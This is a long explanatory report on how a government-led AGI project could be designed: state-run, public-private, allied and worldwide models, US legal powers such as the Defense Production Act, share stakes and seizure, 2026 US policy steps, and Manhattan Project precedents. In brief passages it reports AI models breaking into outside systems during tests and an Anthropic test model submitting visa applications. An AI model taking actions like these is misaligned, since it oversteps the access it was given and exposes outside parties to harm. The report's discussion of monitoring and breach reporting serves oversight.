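# Design options for a government-led AGI project: state-run, public-private and consortium models

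## What is a government-led AGI project, and what must its designers decide?

A government-led AGI project is an effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which one or more governments set the goals and hold final authority, whoever does the technical work. AGI means AI that matches or beats capable humans at essentially all economically useful cognitive work. Private companies do most of the work towards it today. Several researchers and officials have proposed that governments take the lead instead, usually reasoning from a historical model. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of notes from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, identifies two familiar models: the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and CERN, the European physics laboratory. It adds a third, Intelsat, the organisation that set up the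 first global network of communications satellites.

Frontier AI companies are private firms that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training also requires compute, meaning chips and time on them. The total compute used in a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in September 2024, Belfield (2025) put the training compute for OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2, and thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030.

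Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Many of the proposals assume that it could follow AGI quickly through an intelligence explosion, which is very fast progress that occurs when AI does most of the work of improving AI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains that this raises the stakes of the project's design, because whoever governs the project decides what its AGI should aim at and obey, and a large enough explosion would give the project a lead that no outsider could close. It also acknowledges that the project may gain little such lead, because bottlenecks may slow progress and competitors may catch up.

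Definitions of AGI vary widely. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Hein and colleagues, 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) requires a system that does essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that the term's meaning has shifted since it was used only in technical papers. This vagueness matters for a government project because a treaty or statute may tie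 duties to AGI's arrival. Forethought's draft treaty would, if necessary, have an expert committee decide when AGI has arrived.

### Five decisions behind the word "project"

Two proposals can both call for a national or international AGI project and disagree on almost everything else, because designing one involves at least five separate decisions.

The designers must decide who owns the models, meaning who holds the weights and the right to earn money from them. A state can own them, a company can keep them under a government contract, or the members of an international organisation can hold shares in the whole enterprise.

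A government can own an AGI project without doing the technical work itself. It can own a site and pay a company or university to run it, which Americans call a government-owned, contractor-operated arrangement. It can also leave the engineering in the frontier AI companies, where it is now. Belfield thinks a fully state-run American effort is very unlikely, partly because the US government has had little practice with large state-run projects for decades.

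The designers must also decide who pays. Belfield estimates that a data centre capable of a training run of about 10²⁹ FLOP would draw 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people, and require hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. One government could borrow the money, several allied governments could split the cost, or private investors could contribute a share and expect a return.

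A project's funders do not have to be the ones who decide whether to start a larger training run, stop one, or let the public use the result. In Belfield's own proposal, US allies would help pay, but the United States would remain the primary decision-maker and would notify or consult them. Their leverage would be the ability to complain or leave. Other designs give members a formal vote, often weighted in proportion to how much each has invested.

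Finally, designers must decide whether AGI projects outside their own can continue. Centralisation means merging several AGI efforts into one, or banning all but one, and a government can lead a project without doing either. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) stresses that defence contracts and public-private partnerships would let the US government be heavily involved while several projects continued. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that a government could in practice shut outsiders out of frontier training, without formally banning them, by monopolising the necessary computing resources, though whether this is feasible under existing US law is disputed.

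The table shows how four designs typically answer.

| Design | Owner of the models | Technical work | Money | Decisions on training and release | Ban on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-run | One state | State employees or a laboratory's contractor | That state's treasury | Its officials | Likely, by law or by control of chips |
| Public-private | Company, state or both, by contract | Companies | The state and private investors | The state has the last word on agreed matters | Optional |
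| Allied consortium | A joint organisation in which members hold shares | Companies under contract | Members, in proportion to their shares | Members, by weighted vote | Members agree to one |
| Worldwide body | An international organisation | Its own staff or national teams | Member states | Delegates of member states, perhaps with vetoes | Usually, by treaty |

Actual proposals can fit more than one row. Belfield's is both an allied project and a public-private partnership. It is modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which an American company leads the work and allied states buy in at one of three tiers, getting more access to the technology if they pay more. Hastings-Woodhouse examines a purer case, a single American project under direct government control, and describes it as the extreme end of a spectrum.

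One alternative to all four designs is to have no government project and let private companies keep building AGI under regulation. The companies would own the models, do the work, pay for it, and decide on training and release within limits. Rivals would stay in business. Belfield sketches how those limits might develop over time, with developers required to submit a risk assessment before a very large training run, meet security standards, open their data centres to audit, and pass independent tests before releasing a high-risk model.

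How a government project compares with regulated private development depends on how good one expects the regulation to be. Belfield ranked a private, a national and an allied project on seven properties. The allied project came first on five, including legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse; the national project came first on security and the private one on feasibility. These ranks are one researcher's judgement, and the private project Belfield ranked seems to be lightly regulated. Belfield faults companies for giving in to market pressure and ignoring costs that fall on others, but the rules sketched earlier in the same paper would partly correct these faults. Forethought tentatively prefers an international project to well-regulated private development, though it has reservations about bureaucracy and the concentration of power. In an earlier paper, Forethought leaned against centralising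 and argued that the gap between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the choice between one project and several.

### Public AI without AGI

Governments already build a good deal of AI for purposes other than AGI. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025), a Vanderbilt University study, sorts these programmes into four types by the state's approach.

In outsourced provision, the state contracts with private firms. India's national programme, for example, gives researchers and businesses discounted access to more than 18,000 processors that the suppliers still own. Networked collaboration runs through universities and non-profit institutes. In New York's Empire AI, for instance, the state provides funding and scientists guide the technical decisions. State-corporate fusion appears where the government already holds large stakes in industry, as in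 China and the United Arab Emirates. With a public option, the state builds and runs its own service alongside private ones. One example is Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure, a computing system open to public researchers and companies.

Most of the aims are modest by the standards of AGI: computing time for academics, models in languages that the market neglects, better public services and less dependence on foreign suppliers. A country can pursue all of them without taking control of the most capable models or closing any laboratories. The typology is still relevant to AGI projects because Sitaraman and Parek find a trade-off that the designers of those projects also face. Outsourcing is quickest, but it leaves the government dependent on a few firms and less able to understand what it is buying. Public options build the state's own expertise but need large, sustained investment.

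### Why some want such a project and others do not

Advocates worry about theft. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to keep model weights from a determined foreign state without government help. Cost is another motive, since training runs on the scale Belfield projects would strain all but the richest companies. A single project would also have no domestic competitor, and so less reason to cut corners on safety. Others object in principle to private companies holding this power. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and wants it out of the hands of oligarchs. Forethought adds that a company's AGI would by default answer to its chief executive or its shareholders, under rules not designed for governing political power. Rivalry with China is a theme in much of the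 American debate, including a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and a congressional commission's call the same year for a "Manhattan Project-like program".

Opponents see the concentration of power as the main danger. Forethought argues that several competing companies can check and expose one another, whereas the checks inside a single project are policies that its leaders could later abandon. Bureaucracy might slow the work, and fewer competitors might mean fewer new ideas. China might respond to a single Western project by speeding up its own and trying harder to steal the model weights. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misleading AI policy. Opponents also argue that governments could get much of the benefit without a project of their own by requiring strong security and safety testing from private companies.

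### How near AGI may be

Much of the urgency in these proposals comes from the premise that AGI is close. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is the strongest recent statement of that premise. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately and substantially slow down. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

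Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from developers' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's fuller model gives a median of February 2027 once they discard simulated histories that do not fit METR's figure.

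Much therefore depends on one uncertain estimate about one company. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave a below 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November, and the forecasters have not established why the model was wrong. They published quickly and acknowledge that the modelling may contain errors, but they think any errors are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

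A larger panel gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at prediction). Respondents considered a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the job's non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25 per cent chance that it comes after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

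Definitions explain little of this gap. The panel's test adds conditions on price and commercial availability, but it requires less skill than the AI Futures Project's comparison with top experts. The two groups disagree mainly about the pace of progress, and the panel's survey closed months before METR's estimate appeared. The panel may also have underestimated that pace. Its members expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a human expert between three and four hours, with 80 per cent success. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model that had reached three hours and six minutes on this measure.

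The date matters far more to some designs than to others. A contract with existing companies can begin almost at once, because they already have the staff, chips and models. A state that wants to run the work itself must first hire people and build up expertise, unless it takes over an existing company. An allied project takes even longer, because under the allied plan governments agree on a pilot, order the next generation of chips (buyers have already claimed the current one), carry out a trial run, and expand only if it succeeds. Belfield warned that the institutions in the study "may take years or decades". A worldwide body would probably take the longest, because it would need consent from the most governments, including rivals.

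If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, neither international design could complete that path before then. If the panel's median dates are right, governments would have more than twenty years. Because the timing is uncertain, Forethought is drafting terms now, in case political sentiment changes suddenly and governments set up an international project in a hurry.

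## What powers could a government use to create one, and how far has the United States gone?

A government that wanted to set up an AGI project quickly would have to start with the powers it already has. Most frontier AI companies are American, so US powers matter most. These range from asking a company to cooperate to taking it over.

*Soft Nationalization* (2024), a study by the research group Convergence Analysis, was an early catalogue of these powers. It mainly argues that the government could address most of its security concerns by gradually tightening its control over private companies, at less cost than nationalising them. In an essay the same year, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected something closer to the Manhattan Project, with the few hundred people at the core of AGI research moving to a secure site by late 2026, 2027 or 2028.

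AGI could prove decisive in war without requiring a Manhattan-style project. Armies cannot fight without electricity, steel or computers, yet governments mostly buy these from private suppliers and keep secret only the last steps that turn them into weapons. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state controls so much of their supply chain. AGI could follow the more common pattern if a model becomes a weapon only when combined with secret data, plans and equipment. The state could then guard those and leave model-building to industry. The nuclear comparison fits better if the weights alone would give a thief most of the benefit, and if training depends on something scarce that a state can withhold from rivals. Large clusters of advanced chips may be scarce enough.

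### Agreements and purchasing terms

A voluntary agreement needs no statute. The president can ask companies to share models, accept audits or report incidents, and they can agree the same day. But they can also withdraw, and a company that breaks its promise commits no offence. Competitors that coordinate also risk antitrust suits. The Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 law on supplies for national defence, lets officials sponsor an agreement among competitors, who then have a defence against such suits if they keep to its terms.

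Purchasing gives the government more leverage, because it can make security measures or terms of use a condition of a contract. A company that dislikes the terms can decline to sell. Officials can then buy elsewhere, and in national-security purchasing the law also lets them exclude a supplier they judge to be a supply-chain risk. The supplier can challenge its exclusion in court. Congress also limits how much agencies can spend. Purchasing terms usually cover only the product being sold, so officials get a say over the next training run only if the company agrees to that in a contract.

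### Priority orders and control of chips

Under the DPA, the president can require a company to accept a government order and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. He can also decide who gets materials, services and facilities. He can use either power when he considers it necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence.

Presidents have used the Defense Production Act for more than weapons. In March 2020, Trump invoked it to direct General Motors to make ventilators for Covid-19 patients. Biden's 2023 order on AI used it to require companies planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to notify the government and disclose the results of their safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the order did not require companies to run any particular test. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

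The government cannot easily use a priority order to make a company build something new. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a firm may normally reject an order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms. The government would therefore have a stronger legal case for demanding priority access to an existing model than for demanding a retrained one. Neither demand would transfer ownership of the weights. The original Act let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Most of the remaining powers are also temporary, so Congress could end them by not renewing them. A company can also refuse an order and fight it in court. The criminal penalty for wilful refusal is small, at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, though a judge can order the company to comply.

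The power to allocate supplies could matter more than any order to an AI company. Training a frontier model takes a large number of advanced chips, and a few suppliers sell most of them. The president could declare the chips essential to national defence, tell the suppliers to serve a government project first, and make the project's orders large enough to absorb their output. He could do the same with computing time at the big cloud companies. A rival laboratory would keep its staff, weights and legal right to train a larger model, but it would have no machines to train it on. The informal ban that Hastings-Woodhouse describes could work this way without the government nationalising any company.

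Such a ban would take effect slowly. A company could keep training on the chips already in its data centres until it needed more computing power than they could provide. Officials could try to allocate the existing data centres as well, but the owners would have a stronger claim that the government had taken their property without paying for it.

Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the Act appears to allow this, though approval from Congress or the courts would make it more legally secure. However, before the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the Act requires him to find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without significant disruption to that market. A government project's own need for chips might satisfy this test, but a wish to stop competitors from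 training fits it poorly, since the Act is about supplying the nation's defence and does not mention licensing research.

Judges also look for clear authorisation from Congress before they let the executive decide questions of vast economic and political importance, and Congress was not considering AI in 1950. However, courts often defer to presidents on national security. Timing would also favour the government, because a lawsuit can easily outlast a training run, and a laboratory might win its case after it had already lost the race to build AGI.

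### Shares, purchase and seizure

The government can also buy into a company. Its control then depends more on the terms of the purchase than on the number of shares. In August 2025 the US government bought 433 million shares in the chipmaker Intel, a 9.9 per cent stake that made it the largest shareholder. Much of the $8.9 billion price came from unpaid grants that Congress had already funded, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026). The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A single share can give the government more power than it got at Intel. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the US government obtained a "golden share" that lets the president veto certain decisions, including some plant closures.

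A golden share in an AI company could in principle give the government a veto over large training runs or the release of a model. The company would have to agree to it, either willingly or because it needed something from the government, as Nippon Steel needed approval to buy U.S. Steel. Congress can refuse new money for buying shares, but the Intel deal shows that officials can sometimes use money it has already approved for something else. Klaassen counts government stakes in 40 companies by November 2026 and sees them as attempts to gain control with no plan to sell, unlike past bailouts, which were meant to rescue companies. However, the government's stake in Intel is passive, which suggests that shares do not always bring control.

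Buying a leading AI company outright would take willing sellers and, at recent valuations, hundreds of billions of dollars from Congress. If the owners refused to sell, Congress could authorise the government to take the company. The Fifth Amendment would then require "just compensation", which usually means fair market value. That would be hard to determine for a company whose price depends on whether it is about to build AGI. The government would probably still have to pay if it took only the weights and the secret training methods, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment.

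President Wilson's takeover of the railways is a precedent for seizure on this scale. He took control in December 1917 under a statute passed the year before, Congress set terms for paying the owners, and the government returned the lines in 1920. But unlike a railway, whose value lies largely in its track and trains, an AI company gets much of its value from its researchers, and a seizure could not force them to stay.

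The steel seizure case limits what a president could do without Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute authorised this, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman less than two months after the seizure. The majority held that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution.

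Lawyers now rely mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. He reasoned that presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president defies Congress's will. A statute creating an AGI project would put the president in the strongest position. Seizing a company on his own authority would look much like Truman's seizure, particularly since Congress let the DPA's requisition power lapse. Allocating chips is harder to classify. The president would say that the DPA authorised it, and his opponents would say that Congress never meant the Act to go so far.

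### What the United States did in 2026

By early December 2026, none of the administration's known steps amounted to a government-led AGI project. Private companies still decided which models to train and when to release them. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission involves the national laboratories, but its purpose is to apply AI to science.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Lever | What it required of AI companies |
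|---|---|---|---|
| February and March | Dispute with Anthropic | Purchasing terms and exclusion, with a threat to use the DPA | Acceptance of the terms, or loss of government business |
| 2 June | Order on early access to frontier models | Voluntary agreement | Nothing |
| 5 June | Directive on national-security AI | Purchasing terms | Conditions for suppliers only |
| June and July | Proposals for public stakes | Shares | Nothing, unless the proposals went ahead |
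| 29 September | Accord with six companies | Voluntary agreement | Nothing enforceable |
| October | Super Intelligence Force | Voluntary agreement, with a public warning | No new legal duties |

The harshest measures arose from a contract dispute. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the DPA to override those limits and to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since invoking the DPA implied that Claude was essential to national security, while the label implied that Anthropic endangered it.

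Hegseth did not use the DPA. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department applied the label. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. The government had shown that it could punish a supplier through its purchasing decisions, but it had not gained any control over what Anthropic trained. No court had decided whether the DPA can force a company to supply a model without its usual limits.

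On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on frontier models and cybersecurity. It provides for a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework through which developers give the government secure early access to the strongest models, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order expressly does not create a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and companies can ask in advance whether a model is likely to qualify, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

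The companies had already weakened the order before Trump signed it, even though the review it proposed was voluntary. Earlier drafts asked for access 90 days before release, and the final text asks for 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Trump had planned to sign a version on 21 May. Buntz (2026), in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, reports that he dropped it hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks telephoned to argue that 90 days would slow American laboratories against China. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead, Fortune (2026) reported.

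Three days later Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It directs them to bring in advanced models from several vendors and to build high-security computing facilities for running future systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system the forces depend on. Eight AI companies had agreed in May to put their technology on the department's classified networks.

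The approval rule came closest of these steps to final authority over a model, but it covers only systems already in military use. A company can still train a successor and sell it to everyone else without asking permission. The preference for several vendors also points away from centralisation. The White House criticises Biden's policy for leaving the armed forces dependent on single suppliers, a risk that a merged national project would bring back.

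Talk of public ownership began the same week. Deutscher's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026) reported that officials and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed a plan for the company to donate shares to the government. A public fund would hold the shares, and its returns might go to American households. By July, Altman was reportedly suggesting that every leading AI company give the government 5 per cent (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake at that point.

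Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger transfer, a one-time tax of 50 per cent on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in stock, which would require Congress to pass a law. Trump said that his voters' economic views and Sanders's "aren't that far apart", but the plans would have very different effects. A donated 5 per cent would give the public a share of the profits and little influence over training. Half of a company's stock could give the government control if the shares carried full votes. Ackerman goes further and calls for full nationalisation.

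Even a small stake has critics. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Buntz, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that nobody abroad would trust an AI company partly owned by the US government, and compared this to American distrust of the Chinese firm Huawei. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects more broadly, and places the ownership proposals in a long line of calls for political control of new technologies. Marcus's worry matters for any allied project, since partners would have to rely on models in which Washington had a financial interest.

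On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced that Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the accord covers today's models as well as any future system far beyond human ability.

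*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the two-page accord's four layers of control, none of which gives government officials a role. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of getting problems fixed. Companies should also keep their models from breaking into outside systems, as models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI did during tests.

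The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the message to the companies as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

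Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle the technology, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and dual-use applications, and on "model control and accountability".

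Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. One of his vice chairs, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force's leaders have already told companies they will not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

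The warning is sterner than anything in the accord, but the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. Officials would learn what had gone wrong through a reporting system, but it would not let them decide what to train. The 120 days, counted from the adoption of the charter, end on 12 February 2027.

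## What would a project run by the state or its national laboratories look like?

A state-run project would go further than these steps, because the government would set its goals, control its money and own what it made. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, though companies and universities did far more of its work than people often assume.

### How the Manhattan Project was organised

In the summer of 1942 the US Army took over atomic research from a civilian science agency, and in September General Leslie Groves took command. He answered to a small committee of scientists and officers, and he could claim scarce materials ahead of almost every other war programme. The War Department paid for everything and hid the spending in its own budget. A handful of congressional leaders learned the purpose of the money only in early 1944. By the end of 1945 the project had cost about $1.9 billion,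 roughly $35 billion at today's prices.

Groves kept the secret by dividing the work into compartments. Workers were supposed to know only what their jobs required, so most of the workforce, which peaked at about 130,000, did not know they were helping to make a bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, won an exception for his scientists because he thought the design work would stall if they could not discuss it with one another.

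Secrecy also made it harder for scientists to object. An essay in Common Dreams argues that wartime rules suppressed atomic scientists' dissent even after the threat of a German bomb had largely faded. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb before offering Japan clear terms of surrender, but it never reached him.

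Contractors built and ran almost everything. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state. Critics had accused the company of profiteering in the First World War, and it took a fee of one dollar. In return, the government covered its costs and its liability for accidents. At Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran one uranium plant and Union Carbide ran another. The University of California managed Los Alamos. Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for more than 80 per cent of the spending, and Los Alamos for about 4 per cent. Groves had planned to put the scientists at Los Alamos in uniform, but leading physicists refused to come on those terms, so even that laboratory stayed civilian.

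The army decided what to build, supplied the money, land and secrecy, and hired firms that already had the engineering skill, so an AGI project on this pattern would not need thousands of civil servants who can train models. But Groves had an advantage that a modern official would lack. No company was selling atomic bombs in 1942, so he could offer his contractors new work without taking away existing business.

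### The monopoly of 1946

Congress turned the wartime project into a peacetime monopoly with the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body of five members, took over from the army the following January. The Commission owned all the fissionable material in the country and nearly all the plants that could make it. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for atomic weapons. Information about making these weapons was secret from the moment someone thought of it until the Commission chose to release it, even if that person had never worked for the government.

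The US government's monopoly on nuclear technology still allowed competition between its own laboratories. In 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, as a rival to Los Alamos. Congress later loosened the monopoly, letting companies own and run reactors under licence from 1954 and own the fuel from 1964. The 1946 Atomic Energy Act also cut Britain off from research to which British scientists had contributed, and Britain went on to build its own bomb.

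A similar law for AI would give one agency ownership of the most capable weights and the largest clusters of chips, and would make new training methods secret automatically. It would be much harder to carry out than the 1946 law, when Congress took little private property because the government had already paid for nearly all the atomic plants. Private companies own today's frontier models and most of the chips. Their researchers have published many of their methods, and Chinese developers give away the weights of capable models. A state monopoly could therefore control future discoveries much better than existing ones.

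### How a contractor runs a government laboratory

The Commission kept the wartime contractors, and its eventual successor, the Department of Energy, still uses government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) arrangements at sixteen of its seventeen national laboratories. Ordinary arms factories also used GOCO arrangements. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an essay calling for a national AGI partnership, describes how the government financed plants in the Second World War while private firms kept control of operations.

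The department usually owns a laboratory's site, buildings and equipment. It invites bids to run the laboratory and signs a contract, typically for five years with options to extend. The winner is often an organisation that exists only to run the laboratory. For example, UT-Battelle manages Oak Ridge for the department (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers*, 2025). It is a partnership between the University of Tennessee and Battelle, a non-profit research organisation.

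The contractor then hires the staff as its own employees, not civil servants, so federal pay scales do not apply to them. If the department later gives the contract to another bidder, most of them keep their jobs and move to the new contractor.

The department decides what the laboratory should work on and approves its budget, while the contractor decides how to do the work. Federal officials at the site grade the contractor's performance each year, and the grade affects its fee and its chances of a contract extension.

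The government bears most of the financial risk. It pays the contractor's allowable costs as they arise, so the contractor mainly risks losing its fee and the contract. The contractor generally has to pay its own fines, as well as any losses from its managers' wilful misconduct. For nuclear accidents, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 commits the government to covering the contractor's liability to the public, up to a limit of more than $10 billion.

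Government ownership of a site does not guarantee that officials know what is happening there. In 1989 federal agents raided Rocky Flats, a government-owned plant in Colorado that made plutonium parts for warheads, to investigate environmental crimes. The Energy Department had been paying the contractor, Rockwell, performance bonuses for years. Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine.

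In an AGI project, the same kind of contract could give the state ownership of the data centre and the weights, and leave the hiring to a company or university. It would be harder to have officials specify what to build and the contractor decide how. Officials can test whether a warhead meets its specification, but tests may miss faults in an AI model, whose behaviour depends largely on the choice of training data and methods. Officials who left those choices to the contractor would be giving up the decisions that matter most for safety, so the contract would need to let them inspect a training run and stop it. Congress would also have to settle who pays if a state-owned model causes a disaster. Agencies can already indemnify some defence contractors against unusually hazardous risks, but AI has no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act, which covers liability for nuclear accidents.

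### Buying or seizing the companies

A government that wanted to move quickly could take over companies that already have the staff, models and chips. Early in 2026 investors valued OpenAI at about $850 billion and Anthropic at $380 billion. Buying both at those prices would cost more than $1.2 trillion, while the federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, including roughly $900 billion on defence. The purchase would equal about 150 years of funding for the Energy Department's Office of Science, which supports much of the national laboratories' research and gets a little over $8 billion a year.

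The price could be very different by the time the government made an offer, and it doesn't include Google. Google's AI division is part of a company worth several trillion dollars, so officials would have to buy the whole company or separate the models and researchers from the search and cloud businesses that use them.

The Treasury would get these companies' large revenues in return for buying them, but those revenues come from selling access to models. A project that kept its best models secret, as Groves would have done, would give up much of the income that justified the price.

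Keeping the staff might be harder than finding the money. With few exceptions, federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, while in 2025 Meta offered some AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million. A GOCO contract avoids the federal scale, but the law caps the government's reimbursement of each contractor employee's pay, at about $670,000 in 2025. Agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers, and an AGI project would need many exceptions. Buying an AI company would also turn its employees' shares into cash, and some of the most valuable people could then afford to leave. Los Alamos paid its academics roughly what their universities had, and they came because of the war. A government might recruit on similar terms in an obvious emergency, but probably not for a project that many researchers thought unnecessary or dangerous.

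The journalist Spencer Ackerman would pay the owners nothing. In his column of 30 October 2026, he pointed to warnings from inside the industry, including one from an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He also attacked a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. On his reading, it would let regulators block a model only if the model threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause $1 billion of damage. He argued that outsiders cannot tell whether the companies' forecasts are sincere or meant to raise their share prices, because outsiders cannot see inside the laboratories.

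Some readers took the column for a bailout proposal, and one told Ackerman how much France had paid the owners when it nationalised industries in the 1980s. Three days later, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that the owners "should get nothing". He calls the matter a fight over sovereignty that the people must win, and names the Defense Production Act as the tool to use.

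The Act is too weak for this purpose, because it no longer covers seizure and the Constitution requires compensation. Ackerman also reads the bill unfairly, because a threshold for blocking a model does not permit harm below it. His point about visibility is stronger, but inspectors with legal powers could see inside the laboratories without the state owning them. Confiscation would also wipe out the employees' shares, giving them a strong reason to leave. Ackerman objects that the companies are embedding themselves in the security state, but his plan would give that state the models outright.

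Other writers had argued over state ownership before his column appeared. In June, the R Street Institute described a long record of such calls. That record is a reason for caution, but the people building earlier technologies did not warn that they could cause extinction. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) attacked the Trump administration's stakes in private companies as hypocrisy from people who had called Democrats socialists.

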